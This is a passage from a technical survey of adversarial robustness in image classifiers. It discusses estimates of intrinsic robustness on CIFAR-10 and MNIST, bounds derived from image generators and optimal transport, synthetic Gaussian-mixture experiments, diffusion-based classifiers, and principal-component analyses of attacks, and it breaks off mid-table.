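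These certificates depend on the encoder's local Lipschitz constant as well as on the Gaussian shape. This constant is the greatest factor by which the encoder can stretch a small change to the image. The formula for the nearest-ellipsoid classifier gives a safe distance in feature space, which the method divides by the constant. The paper estimates the constant from a sample of nearby points, using a statistical method called CLEVER. If the encoder stretches some unsampled change by more than the estimated factor, the certified distance is too large, and an attacker could fool the classifier within it even if the features were perfectly Gaussian.

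## Estimates of the robustness that image datasets allow

A Gaussian fits an image class only roughly, so a limit on robustness that holds for Gaussians may not hold for photographs. Several groups have therefore estimated the limit directly from images. Most of them estimate intrinsic robustness, the highest robustness that any classifier could reach on a distribution if its error rate on unaltered images is at least α. They usually set α near the error rate of the best existing classifiers on unaltered images.

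### Searching for an error region that grows slowly

An attacker who can move an image by up to ε can cause an error on every image within ε of a classifier's error region. Among classifiers with clean error α, the most robust is therefore the one whose error region gains the least probability when expanded by ε. Its robustness is one minus the probability of the expanded region.

Finding that region exactly would require knowing the distribution and comparing every possible region. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, replaced probabilities with counts of images and searched only simple shapes. Against ℓ2 attacks, their error region is a union of balls centred on training images. Against ℓ∞ attacks, it is everything outside a set of T boxes, which they place as follows:

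1. Sort the training images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, so that images in crowded areas come first.
2. Take the most crowded share of the images, group them into T clusters and draw a box around each cluster.
3. Adjust that share until about α of the images lie outside all the boxes.
4. Enlarge the outside region by ε and count the test images that fall into it.

The boxes cover the crowded areas because an error region that touched a dense cluster would cover much of it if enlarged slightly. The shapes are simple so that the counts also hold for new images. When the researchers tried regions defined by a neural network, the results on the training images differed widely from those on new images.

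Any region that the search finds is one that a classifier could have, and a better region may exist. Apart from sampling error, the method can therefore only underestimate intrinsic robustness. The researchers compared their regions with leading robust classifiers of the time:

| Images and budget | Classifier: clean error | Classifier: error under attack | Region found: share of images | Region after enlargement |
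|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 1.20% | 10.70% | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.5 | 1.00% | 20.00% | 1.08% | 2.12% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.70% | 52.96% | 14.22% | 29.21% |

For ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST, the classifier seemed close to the limit on robustness. For CIFAR-10, the gap between classifier and limit was almost 24 percentage points, and Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration of measure could not be the only cause of adversarial examples.

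The CIFAR-10 figure corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 71%, and later classifiers have reached about 70%. These classifiers are still below the limit that applies to them, because they also make fewer clean errors and the limit rises as the clean error falls. When the same search used a region that held 5.94% of the images, the enlarged region held 18.13%, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 82%.

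A slowly growing region proves only that concentration does not force a classifier with that clean error to be fragile. The corresponding classifier would label every image outside the region correctly and every image inside it incorrectly, so building it requires already knowing all the correct labels. The researchers say that learning such a classifier may be much harder than finding the region, or even infeasible.

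### Half-spaces raise the estimate

The box search was also far from optimal. Prescott and colleagues replaced the boxes with half-spaces. Their isoperimetric inequality implies that half-spaces are the best error regions for some Gaussians. Enlarging a half-space gives another half-space, so the images in the enlarged region can be counted exactly. If the half-space contains all images x with wᵀx + b ≤ 0, an image outside it is at distance (wᵀx + b)/‖w‖₂ from it in ℓ2 and (wᵀx + b)/‖w‖₁ in ℓ∞, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

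A good half-space has a direction w along which the images vary a lot and, for ℓ∞ attacks, a small ‖w‖₁. The search tries each principal component of the data with its entries raised to various powers, and keeps the half-space that grows least. Powers above 1 shift the weight onto fewer pixels, which lowers ‖w‖₁ relative to ‖w‖₂.

The researchers first tested both searches on a problem with a known answer, using 30,000 points from a round Gaussian with 784 coordinates and a standard deviation of 1. For an ℓ∞ budget of 1, the region with 5% of the probability that grows least reaches 25.95%. The half-space search found a region that grew to 26.37%, and the best region from the box search grew to 89.75%.

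On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the half-space held 5.22% of the test images before enlargement and 6.28% after, so the estimate of intrinsic robustness rose from about 82% to above 93%. Trained classifiers therefore again fell short of the estimated limit. On MNIST at 0.3, the half-space grew only from 1.25% to 1.75%, which indicates that the 2019 limit was close to the MNIST classifier's robustness because of the search method.

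These figures are statistically reliable, although the general theorem is too weak to guarantee them. For an error of δ, the theorem requires on the order of n log n/δ² images, where n is the number of coordinates. With 3,072 coordinates and an error of one percentage point, that is about 250 million images even if the unknown constant is 1. But the researchers chose each half-space using one half of the data and counted images in the other half, so with 30,000 test images, the standard error of a count near 6% is about 0.14 percentage points.

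A region can grow slowly even if it is unrelated to the classes. Suppose a classifier errs whenever a particular pixel is very bright, and that pixel's brightness is roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.25. A change of 8/255 is an eighth of a standard deviation, so an error region containing 5.2% of the images grows to only about 6.7%. The classifier's robust accuracy would be 93%, but no training method would produce a classifier with these errors.

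### A check of the flat Gaussian model

The half-space counts also make it possible to test the Gaussian models against images. In the 2019 experiments, a half-space on CIFAR-10 grew from 5.27% of the images to 5.93% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.49. If the images were Gaussian and the half-space cut across their widest direction, with standard deviation s, the growth would satisfy

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.0527) + 0.49/s) = 0.0593,

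which gives an s of about 8.4. None of the papers makes this calculation, and it is rough, because the growth amounts to only 66 of the 10,000 test images. Budgets of 0.245 and 0.98 give 8.7 and 9.6.

For comparison, the pixel values of CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the total variance is about 190. The first principal component holds about 29% of this variance, so the standard deviation along it is about 7.4. The table shows how a half-space containing 5.27% of the images would grow under a flat Gaussian whose widest direction has this standard deviation, and under a round Gaussian with the same total variance.

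| ℓ2 budget | Measured on CIFAR-10 | Flat Gaussian | Round Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.245 | 5.58% | 5.6% | 26% |
| 0.49 | 5.93% | 6.0% | 63% |
| 0.98 | 6.47% | 6.9% | 99% |

Image classes are close to flat Gaussians and very far from round ones, so theorems about round Gaussians are of little use in estimating how robust a CIFAR-10 classifier could be.

The same calculation supports the flat Gaussian less well for MNIST. A half-space grew from 1.18% to 9.73% at a budget of 3.16, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.3, but the first principal component of MNIST has a standard deviation of only about 2.3. Under a Gaussian of that width, the half-space would grow to at least 19%. The digits apparently have a longer tail in that direction than a Gaussian, so the Gaussian limit is too strict for them.

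Both checks cover only the widest direction of a whole dataset, not of a single class. They don't test whether the images are Gaussian along the flat directions.

### Errors on ambiguous images

Intrinsic robustness as defined so far does not depend on the labels, so reassigning every label at random would leave the estimate unchanged, although it would make the classes impossible to learn. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, proved that for two round Gaussian classes, the slowest-growing error region is a half-space at the far end of one class, where the images are easiest to classify.

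Suppose two Gaussian classes have means at +1 and −1 on a line and a standard deviation of 1, and each point's correct label is that of the nearer mean. A classifier misclassifies 1% of points, and an adversary can move any point by up to 0.5. If the errors are the most extreme points on one side, 3% of points are errors or lie within 0.5 of one. If the errors lie in a strip next to the boundary, as they would if the classifier's boundary were slightly misplaced, the figure is 25%. A trained classifier is much more likely to err in the strip.

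Zhang and Evans therefore restricted the search to regions whose images people find hard to label. They used CIFAR-10H, a collection of labels that many people gave to each CIFAR-10 test image. The label uncertainty of an image is

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (largest share for any other label).

If an image's official label is "cat", and 60% of people call it a cat and 30% call it a dog, its uncertainty is 0.7. The uncertainty is 0 when everyone agrees with the official label, and 2 when everyone agrees on a different one. The average for all test images is below 0.1, but the images that leading robust classifiers mislabel average between 0.17 and 0.23.

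The researchers required the error region to have an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17. For classifiers with a clean error of about 8% and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, this lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy from 90% to about 82%. The best classifier at the time had a robust accuracy of 66%, so label uncertainty accounted for about a third of the gap between that classifier and the original limit.

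The 82% limit is tentative. A future classifier might make its errors on less ambiguous images, in which case the limit would not apply. The search was also heuristic. It used unions of hypercubes for ℓ∞ attacks, and a better search could raise the figure, as searching over half-spaces raised the earlier estimate.

Zhang and Evans also let a trained classifier decline to answer on the most ambiguous 2% of images. Its clean accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.3% and its robust accuracy from 59.5% to 60.4%. If all the declined images had been errors, robust accuracy would have reached 60.7%. So attacks succeed on nearly all the very ambiguous images, but these are a small part of the 40% of images on which attacks succeed.

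### Limits from image generators

Another way to estimate the limit is to replace the photographs with the output of an image generator, whose distribution is easier to analyse. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) consider a generator g that turns d random numbers from an isotropic Gaussian into an image. They assume that g is smooth, which in the simplest case means that moving its input by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt, for some constant L.

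The classifier's labels divide the space of hidden numbers into regions. If no region holds more than half of the probability, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that most points are close to a region with a different label. Since g stretches distances by at most L, the corresponding images are close too. The share of images that an attacker can move to a different label with a change of length η is at least

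1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)).

For η = 2L the bound is 83%. It counts changes of label, so it also applies to a classifier that makes no errors. If g is linear, the images form a flat Gaussian with at most d wide directions, and L is the standard deviation along the widest. The result therefore extends the flat Gaussian model to curved sets of images.

The researchers trained generators with 100 latent variables on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and estimated how much the generators stretch distances. For a quarter of CIFAR-10 images, the bound implies that the label changes within a distance of 10% of the typical image length. The corresponding distance was 0.2% for a network with adversarial training and about 0.02% for two ordinary networks.

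Part of this gap arises because the bound applies an estimate of the largest stretch to every direction, while real generators stretch some directions more than others. The researchers also measured distances between latent vectors, where stretching plays no part. These distances were about 40% of the theoretical limit for SVHN and between 16% and 23% for CIFAR-10.

The rest of the gap provides evidence about flat directions. Restricting the attacker to images that the generator can produce made the distance 21 to 30 times as large for the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, but only about four times as large for the network with adversarial training. The ordinary networks were therefore especially fragile to changes that the generator never makes, as the boundary-tilting argument predicts.

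Fawzi and colleagues give a remedy that in principle works for this extra fragility. They modify any classifier to replace its input with the nearest image the generator can produce, then label that image. If changing the original classifier's answer on a generated image takes a change of at least r within the generator's images, changing the modified classifier's answer takes a change of at least r/2 in any direction. This is because when an altered image is within r/2 of the original, which is itself a generated image, the nearest generated image is also within r/2 of the altered one, and therefore within r of the original.

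The theory also covers a generator that only approximates the real distribution. If moving the generated images onto the real ones takes an average distance of δ, the bound on the average distance to a different label increases by δ. This makes the bound too loose for photographs. Two random CIFAR-10 images are about 19 apart in ℓ2 distance, so a mismatch of 5% of that distance would add about 1 to the bound, twice the common ℓ2 perturbation budget of 0.5.

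Fawzi and colleagues also concluded that if people are robust to small changes, no smooth generator with very many latent variables can describe natural images. Schmidt and colleagues used the same conclusion as an objection. Fawzi and colleagues suggested that low-dimensional or non-smooth generators are more realistic, for instance ones that use a different function for each class.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, computed the bound with a separate generator for each class. A single generator for all MNIST digits had an estimated L of 27, which made the bound of Fawzi and colleagues uninformative for ℓ2 budgets below 3. With one generator per digit, their listed values of L are mostly around 8, because digits of the same class vary less.

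When each class has its own generator, the classes can lie far apart, so a classifier that makes no errors may have no adversarial examples. The bound therefore depends on clean error again. If a classifier mislabels a share α of every class, an attacker can cause errors on at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L) of the images, minus a small allowance for places where the generator stretches distances by more than a factor of L. With α = 15%, L = 15 and ε = 2, this is about 18%.

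The researchers used a generator trained on ImageNet to make 32 × 32 pictures of ten classes, and trained robust classifiers on these pictures. For ℓ2 budgets, the results were:

| ℓ2 budget | Upper limit from the bound | Best trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| 2 | 81.8% | 49.1% |
| 3 | 80.0% | 27.8% |

The training and test images came from the generator, so a mismatch between the generator and photographs cannot explain this gap. Errors in the estimate of L cannot explain it either. The researchers estimated L from 2,000 random changes around each of 1,000 points. Random changes in 120 dimensions usually miss the direction of greatest stretch, so the estimate is too low, and a larger L would raise the upper limit and widen the gap.

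To find out whether the limit is attainable, Zhang and colleagues attacked the classifiers with generated images only. Robust accuracy was then much higher and, for the ImageNet classes, close to the limit. They prove that for any classifier, there is another that is as robust to every attack as the first is to generated images. However, this second classifier must correctly label every image the generator cannot make, so it may not be learnable. Attacks restricted to generated images are also hard to carry out, as the researchers acknowledge, and a weak attack overstates robustness.

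### Pairing images from different classes

Optimal transport gives a limit on robustness that uses the labels and applies even to classifiers that make no errors on clean images. If two images of different classes are less than 2ε apart, an attacker can turn both into the same picture halfway between them. A classifier must give that picture a single label, so it classifies at most one of the two images correctly under attack.

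In a dataset with N images in each of two classes, one can pair images from different classes that lie within 2ε of each other, where ε is the largest perturbation allowed, without using any image twice. If at most M such pairs can be formed, every classifier errs on at least M of the 2N images under attack. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that this bound is exact, since some classifier errs on exactly M. For continuous distributions, finding the largest share of pairs becomes an optimal transport problem, in which one moves the probability of one class onto the other so that as little as possible moves farther than 2ε.

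They computed the limit for pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The gap between the limit and the best robust classifiers grew with the budget and was largest for CIFAR-10. Prescott and colleagues report that the unavoidable error is close to zero for the usual ℓ∞ budgets. At 8/255, two CIFAR-10 images form a pair only if they differ by at most 16/255 in each of their 3,072 values, and almost no cat image is that close to a dog image.

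With more than two classes, an exact limit on robustness must take into account groups of images larger than pairs. Three images from three classes may all be within ε of the same picture, and a classifier then makes at least two errors on them, whereas a single pair accounts for only one. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also uses optimal transport to bound the error of every classifier, and derives more explicit bounds from the high-dimensional geometry of each class.

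Pal and colleagues used their theorem that localised, well-separated classes have a robust classifier to make a similar estimate for all ten CIFAR-10 classes. They treated the 10,000 test images as the entire distribution and sorted them by distance to their nearest neighbour, most isolated first. For each m, they kept the first m images, measured the smallest distance between kept images of different classes, and recorded the share of each class kept. The theorem then guarantees, for each m, a classifier with a certain robust accuracy at a certain budget, and they plotted the results as a curve.

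Pal and colleagues caution that the curve holds only for these 10,000 images and that the real distribution may be arbitrarily complex. This matters because any finite set of distinct images allows a robust classifier if the budget is small enough. A classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest image in the set will make no errors on those images when they are changed by less than half the smallest distance between images of different classes.

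In high dimensions, the smallest distance between images of different classes can be large even when the classes are identical. Suppose both classes are the same round Gaussian, with 3,072 coordinates and a standard deviation of 0.25 in each, and a dataset has 5,000 images of each class. Two images are typically about 19.6 apart, and even the closest two are about 18 apart. The nearest-image rule therefore classifies every image in this dataset correctly after any ℓ2 change of up to about 9, but no classifier can do better than guessing on new images.

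The optimal transport calculation fails in the same way on this dataset. It finds no pairs at any budget below 9, so it gives an unavoidable error of zero, although the true figure is 50%. An unavoidable error well above zero would be evidence of a real limit, but a small sample is likely to give an error near zero whether or not the classes can be separated.

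## Experiments on synthetic images with a known best classifier

Nobody knows the distribution that real photographs come from, so a sample of them cannot show how good the best possible classifier is. Richardson and Weiss avoided this problem by fitting a mixture of flat Gaussians to each class of real images, then drawing new images from the mixtures to train and test classifiers. Because they knew the distribution of these images, they could compute the Bayes-optimal classifier, attack it, and compare it with networks trained on the same data.

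### Fifteen datasets in two versions

Twelve of the datasets came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with labels such as male or female, smiling or not, and with or without eyeglasses. The other three came from pairs of MNIST digits (0 and 6, 2 and 7, 4 and 5). The face mixtures had one Gaussian for every 1,000 training images, and each Gaussian had ten wide directions. The digit mixtures had 25 Gaussians per class, with six wide directions each. The optimal classifier was close to 100% accurate on every dataset.

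Each dataset had two versions, which approximate the conditions of Richardson and Weiss's theorems on equal and unequal flatness. For equal flatness, they replaced all the fitted noise levels with a standard deviation of 0.01, about 2.5 steps on the 255-step pixel scale. For unequal flatness, they added to each class one round Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every pixel value. Images drawn from these Gaussians look like an average face with heavy noise. The centres of the two Gaussians lie on opposite sides of the average image along the 50th principal component, a direction in which the images vary little.

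The static makes the optimal classifier fragile. When an attacker moves a face far enough off its own thin Gaussian, the two round Gaussians account for nearly all of both classes' density at that point. The classifier's output then depends mainly on which round Gaussian's centre is nearer, and a small step along the 50th component can change that.

Richardson and Weiss set no limit on the size of the attacker's changes. They measured how large a change it took to alter the prediction, and averaged the ℓ2 length over successful attacks. On the face images, they could hardly see changes with an average length below 1.5, while changes of around 3 made the faces look clearly different.

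| Dataset | Optimal classifier, equal flatness | Optimal classifier, unequal flatness |
|---|---|---|
| Male or female | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Smiling or not | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| 0 or 6 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

The equal-flatness results also agree with the theorem in magnitude. In the male/female data, the average distance from an image to the nearest flat sheet of the other class was 6.2, and the theorem predicts that an attacker needs to move an image about half that distance.

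The unequal-flatness results show that the behavior described by the second theorem also occurs outside the limiting case, with a realistic number of dimensions and a finite difference in flatness. They are weak evidence about photographs, however, because no ordinary class of photographs contains a cloud of static.

### Networks trained on the same images

Richardson and Weiss then trained other classifiers on the equal-flatness datasets, where they knew that an accurate and robust classifier existed. They trained a convolutional network, a linear support vector machine, and a support vector machine with a radial kernel. The radial kernel machine scores an image by its ℓ2 distances to stored training images, with nearby ones counting most. The table gives the average ℓ2 change needed to fool each classifier.

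| Dataset | Optimal | Convolutional network | Linear machine | Radial-kernel machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| 0 or 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| 4 or 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The network was vulnerable in all 15 cases, although it was at least 98% accurate on unaltered images. On these three face datasets, fooling it took about a quarter of the change that the optimal classifier withstood. On the two pairs of digits, it took 60% to 70% of that change.

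Richardson and Weiss generated up to a million fresh images during training and found no significant gain in robustness. Wider and deeper versions of the network did no better. The network also learned a fragile boundary in a simpler test, where each class consisted of noisy copies of a single face photograph and was therefore a round Gaussian in 49,152 dimensions.

Adversarial training produced a robust network at only one of the settings tried, and that network was much less accurate than the optimal classifier. The optimal classifier for these images is both accurate and robust, so the loss of accuracy comes from the training method or the network. On photographs, where the best classifier is unknown, such a loss could also come from a conflict between accuracy and robustness in the data.

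The radial-kernel machine's accuracy averaged 95% on the 12 face datasets and fell to 86% for brown hair, where the network reached 99%. Its robustness figures are less certain than the others. An attacker with no limit on the size of the change can always replace an image with one from the other class, so a flawless attack would fool every classifier on every image. But on the eyeglasses data, the attack on the kernel machine failed on 22% of the images, all of which the machine had labelled correctly before the attack. An attack that fails this often may also find larger changes than necessary when it succeeds, which would make the machine look more robust than it is. However, the average change leaves out the failures, and some of those images may really be hard to attack, so it could also understate the robustness.

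### The same comparison on real photographs

Richardson and Weiss repeated the comparison on real CelebA faces for five of the labels. The network and the linear machine were again easy to fool, and the kernel machine was not. The kernel machine's accuracy averaged 90%, compared with 92.5% for the network.

Classifiers trained on ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as cat and deer, ranked in the same order of robustness. But the kernel machine was on average 7 percentage points less accurate than the network, so these experiments don't show that a classifier can be robust and also match a network's accuracy on photographs.

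A follow-up study, *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (Hagai and Weiss, 2024), compared adversarially trained networks with an even simpler classifier on more pairs. This classifier gives each image the label of the nearest training image. If the nearest dog is at ℓ2 distance 8 from a new image and the nearest frog is at distance 10, no change shorter than 1 can alter the label.

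The table gives average test accuracy over all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The adversarially trained network had its settings tuned separately for each pair.

| Classifier | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | ℓ2 budget 1.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest training image | 75.1% | 58.8% | 53.0% |
| Adversarially trained network | 92.7% | 73.4% | 27.9% |
| Ordinary network | 86.0% | 32.5% | 13.5% |

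Hagai and Weiss conclude that adversarial training falls short of the robustness of the nearest-neighbour rule, and they found the same when they tested 69 adversarially trained networks from a public leaderboard with ℓ2 attacks. But a classifier that always answers "dog" is right on half the images of a pair under any attack. At the ℓ2 budget, which is more than three times the 0.5 that the leaderboard uses for ℓ2 attacks, the nearest-neighbour rule beats this classifier by only three percentage points.

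The result shows that the networks' robustness was specific to the attacks they had trained on. Hagai and Weiss suggest applying the nearest-neighbour rule to better features rather than to pixels.

### Whether learning is at fault

Richardson and Weiss infer that adversarial examples are often an avoidable fault of learning. This is hard to dispute for their equal-flatness datasets, because a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, and training the network on a million images did not produce it. The inference extends to photographs only if the synthetic classes resemble real ones in the respects that matter for robustness.

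Networks trained on the synthetic faces and tested on real ones were on average 5 percentage points less accurate than networks trained on real faces. The synthetic images therefore contain most of what a network needs to recognise a smile or a pair of glasses. However, the synthetic task is easier, since networks labelled the synthetic smiles perfectly but reached only 88% accuracy on real ones. The real classes therefore probably lie closer together or overlap.

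The blurriness of the mixture images may matter more, because real classes may differ in faint patterns that the mixtures leave out. An accurate classifier for photographs may then have to use those patterns and so be fragile, even though the optimal classifier for the blurred faces is not.

Richardson and Weiss imposed a further assumption, that the classes are equally flat. The noise level of 0.01 in every direction is more than ten times the standard deviation that Salvatore and colleagues estimated for the flattest directions of CIFAR-10 classes, so it hides any difference between the classes below 0.01. Richardson and Weiss acknowledge that real data may contain such differences in variance. They attacked the optimal classifier in the equalised version and in the version with static, and real classes could lie anywhere between the two.

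*Adversarial robustness for latent models* reports an experiment that kept the fitted noise levels. The images were 0s and 6s drawn from mixtures of ten flat Gaussians, and the optimal classifier was harder to fool when the Gaussians had fewer wide directions. For one randomly chosen 6, the change needed to fool the classifier had an ℓ2 length of 22.6 with one wide direction, 11 with ten and 7 with a hundred.

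These lengths are implausibly large, since the diagonal of the whole image cube is only 28. The attack computed each perturbation against a neural network trained on the same images, then tried it on the optimal classifier. Richardson and Weiss attacked their optimal classifier for 0s and 6s directly and needed perturbations of average length 2.98. Their mixtures were somewhat different, but most of the gap probably comes from the indirect attack being weaker. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the fitted noise levels make the optimal classifier fragile.

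The conclusion is also limited because Richardson and Weiss used an old, small reference network from CleverHans, a software library for adversarial attacks. Hagai and Weiss later included much larger networks in their tests, but used real images. The failure of ordinary training on the synthetic faces is therefore well documented only for one family of small networks.

### Curves whose label a program can compute

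Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied a different artificial task with a larger network and far more data. Each image is a 60 × 60 pixel drawing of a curve, and the task is to tell whether the curve crosses itself. A program draws the curve from 1,200 random numbers and computes the correct label from its geometry. The task uses no photographs and no Gaussian model of a class.

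A standard network, ResNet-34, reached 98.75% accuracy after training on 66 million images, but only 89.35% after training on 32,768. Most of the remaining errors at 66 million images were hard cases. A tiny change to the random numbers was enough to change the true label for 53% of the misclassified images, compared with 6% of ordinary ones.

The researchers then attacked the network in two ways:

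- When the attacker could change only the random numbers, so that every altered image was still a drawing of a curve, accuracy never fell below 94.8%. The researchers recomputed the true label after each change.
- When the attacker could change pixels directly, an ℓ2 budget of 0.15 reduced accuracy to 12.86%. Changes of this size were very hard to see.

Even with almost unlimited data, the network was vulnerable to changes that no curve in the dataset could produce. This agrees with Richardson and Weiss's finding that a million images did not help.

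Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to every pixel of the training images raised accuracy under the same pixel attack from 12.86% to 92.84%. The remaining errors were again mostly hard cases.

The two-coordinate example with uninformative B shows how noise can do this. Without noise, the fragile weights (1, 10) are as accurate as the robust weights (1, 0), so training may settle on either. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to both coordinates, the fragile weights classify only 76% of the noisy images correctly, while the robust weights classify 84% correctly.

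The size of the noise may explain why one network learned to resist its attacker and the other did not, though neither study tested this. The attacker's change of 0.15 is less than two standard deviations of the noise that Kindermans and Staats used, so the training images included many displacements that large in every direction. Richardson and Weiss's synthetic faces also contain noise in every direction, but its standard deviation is only 0.01. The change that fooled the network on smiling faces, 0.86, is 86 times that, so no training image would have exposed the weakness.

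Kindermans and Staats doubt that their result would carry over to ImageNet. Noise training had helped much less in earlier tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their network needed many times more images than ImageNet contains, and ImageNet's labels are sometimes ambiguous. The defence also weakened on larger images. At 120 × 120 pixels, accuracy under attack was 88.52%, down from 92.84% on smaller images, with the attacker's budget doubled to 0.30 to keep the change per pixel the same. They expect adversarial examples to persist even with a larger and cleaner ImageNet.

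### Classifiers built from richer image generators

Some generators other than mixtures of flat Gaussians also have a computable best classifier. Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, used normalising flows, which turn Gaussian noise into images through a function that can be run backwards. Such a function loses no information, so the lowest possible error on the images equals the lowest possible error on the Gaussians behind them, which the researchers could compute. They generated artificial versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and found that networks came very close to the lowest possible error in some cases but not all.

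They did not measure robustness, and the shortcut for accuracy does not apply to robustness. The function stretches some directions and squeezes others, so two classes that are far apart as Gaussians may be close together as images. But one could run any image backwards through the function, classify the result with the best rule for the Gaussians, and attack the combined classifier. That would repeat Richardson and Weiss's experiment without flat Gaussian pieces.

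Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, generate much sharper images than these mixtures and can also be used as classifiers. To classify an image, one adds noise to it at many levels, has the model predict that noise once for each class, and picks the class with the smallest average error. This procedure approximates the Bayes-optimal rule for the model's distribution because the error yields a lower bound on the image's log-density under each class.

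Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, first worked out how a diffusion model with the lowest possible loss on a fixed set of images would behave. The resulting classifier compares an input with a weighted average of the set's images from each class, and it resisted every attack at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets. Because the set included the test images, this result doesn't show how the classifier would do on new images. The nearest-image rule's success on a finite dataset has the same limitation.

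The trained models are more informative. Chen and colleagues evaluated them on 512 CIFAR-10 test images, so each percentage has a standard error of up to about two points.

| Classifier | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density estimated by a score-based model | 95.04% | 0% | 0% |
| Density estimated by an energy-based model | 92.90% | 8.20% | 26.37% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% |
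| Diffusion classifier with a clean-up step | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% |
| Best network trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% |

The first two rows show that estimating class densities is not enough for robustness. Richardson and Weiss had warned of this, because even the true densities give a fragile classifier when the classes differ in flatness.

The diffusion classifier may do better partly because it compares the classes at many noise levels. If one class has a standard deviation of 0.001 along some direction and another has 0.01, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction brings both to about 0.1. The difference in flatness then has almost no effect on the comparison at that noise level.

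Most of the robustness to ℓ∞ attacks comes from the clean-up step, which changes each pixel by up to 8/255 before classification to make the image more probable under the diffusion model, regardless of class. This step is hard to attack because its exact gradient takes a lot of memory to compute, and Chen and colleagues could compute it only for a version with one clean-up iteration instead of five. That version kept 69.53% accuracy under the exact attack and 69.92% under their usual approximate attack, which suggests that the approximation is adequate. However, they had cut the measured accuracy of an earlier diffusion-based defence from 71.29% to 44.53% by attacking it better, so this method's 75.67% could fall too.

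A certificate would rule that out. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the researchers adapted the diffusion classifier to noisy images and combined it with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning class gets at least a share p of the votes and the runner-up at most a share q, then no ℓ2 change shorter than

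(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

can alter the outcome. With σ = 0.5, p = 90% and q = 10%, this distance is 0.64. The Gaussian in the formula is the added noise, so the guarantee holds whatever the shape of the classes.

On CIFAR-10 the method certified 82.2% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 54.5% at 0.75. The nearest-ellipsoid classifier on pretrained features certified 78.2% at 0.5, but its certificates depend on an estimated Lipschitz constant, whereas smoothing needs only enough votes to bound p and q with high confidence. Smoothing takes a lot of computation, however, since 10,000 noisy copies, 1,000 noise levels and ten classes require 100 million predictions for a single image.

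These tests used photographs, whose true densities are unknown, so they can't show how far a diffusion classifier is from the best possible one. They do show that a generative model can provide robustness without training on attacks. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) did this with less computation by training small classifiers on the internal features of an unmodified diffusion model. These classifiers were meaningfully robust but had lower clean and robust accuracy than the best adversarially trained networks.

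*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that the most competitive classifiers still rely on adversarial training. It uses diffusion models only during training, as a source of extra images and of features for the network to imitate, so they don't have to be run on every test image. Both uses improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

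## Tests of the models' predictions on trained networks

Nobody knows the best classifier for photographs, but the simple models also make testable predictions about trained networks. The most direct prediction, from the flat Gaussian model, is that attacks should mostly move images along flat directions.

### Perturbations along principal components

Linear classifiers behave as the model predicts. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) broke down their weights by principal component and found that many components with very little variance had large weights. A low-variance component needs a large weight to influence the output as much as a high-variance one does. The best attack on a linear classifier is a multiple of its weight vector, so it changes the input most along these heavily weighted components. When the classifier could use only the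 highest-variance components, this pattern mostly disappeared, and the classifier became significantly more robust but lost a little accuracy.

*Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) measured each image along every principal component, in units of that component's standard deviation. On Tiny-ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, adversarial images varied much more than clean ones along the flattest components, enough to detect them reliably. But these units magnify any change along a flat direction. If the standard deviation is 0.001, a shift of 0.005 counts as five standard deviations, whether it comes from an attack or random noise. The result shows that attacked images are unusual along flat directions, but not that attacks mostly change images along those directions.

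Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, measured attacks on 12 convolutional networks, three for each of four datasets: CIFAR-10, an augmented CIFAR-10, SVHN and CINIC-10 (a larger collection with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10). For 10,000 images per network, he found a nearby point on the decision boundary and calculated how much of the change from the image to that point lay along each principal component.

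| Principal components | Share of the images' variance | Share of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Widest | 70% | about 1% or less |
| Middle | 29% | roughly 20% to 60% |
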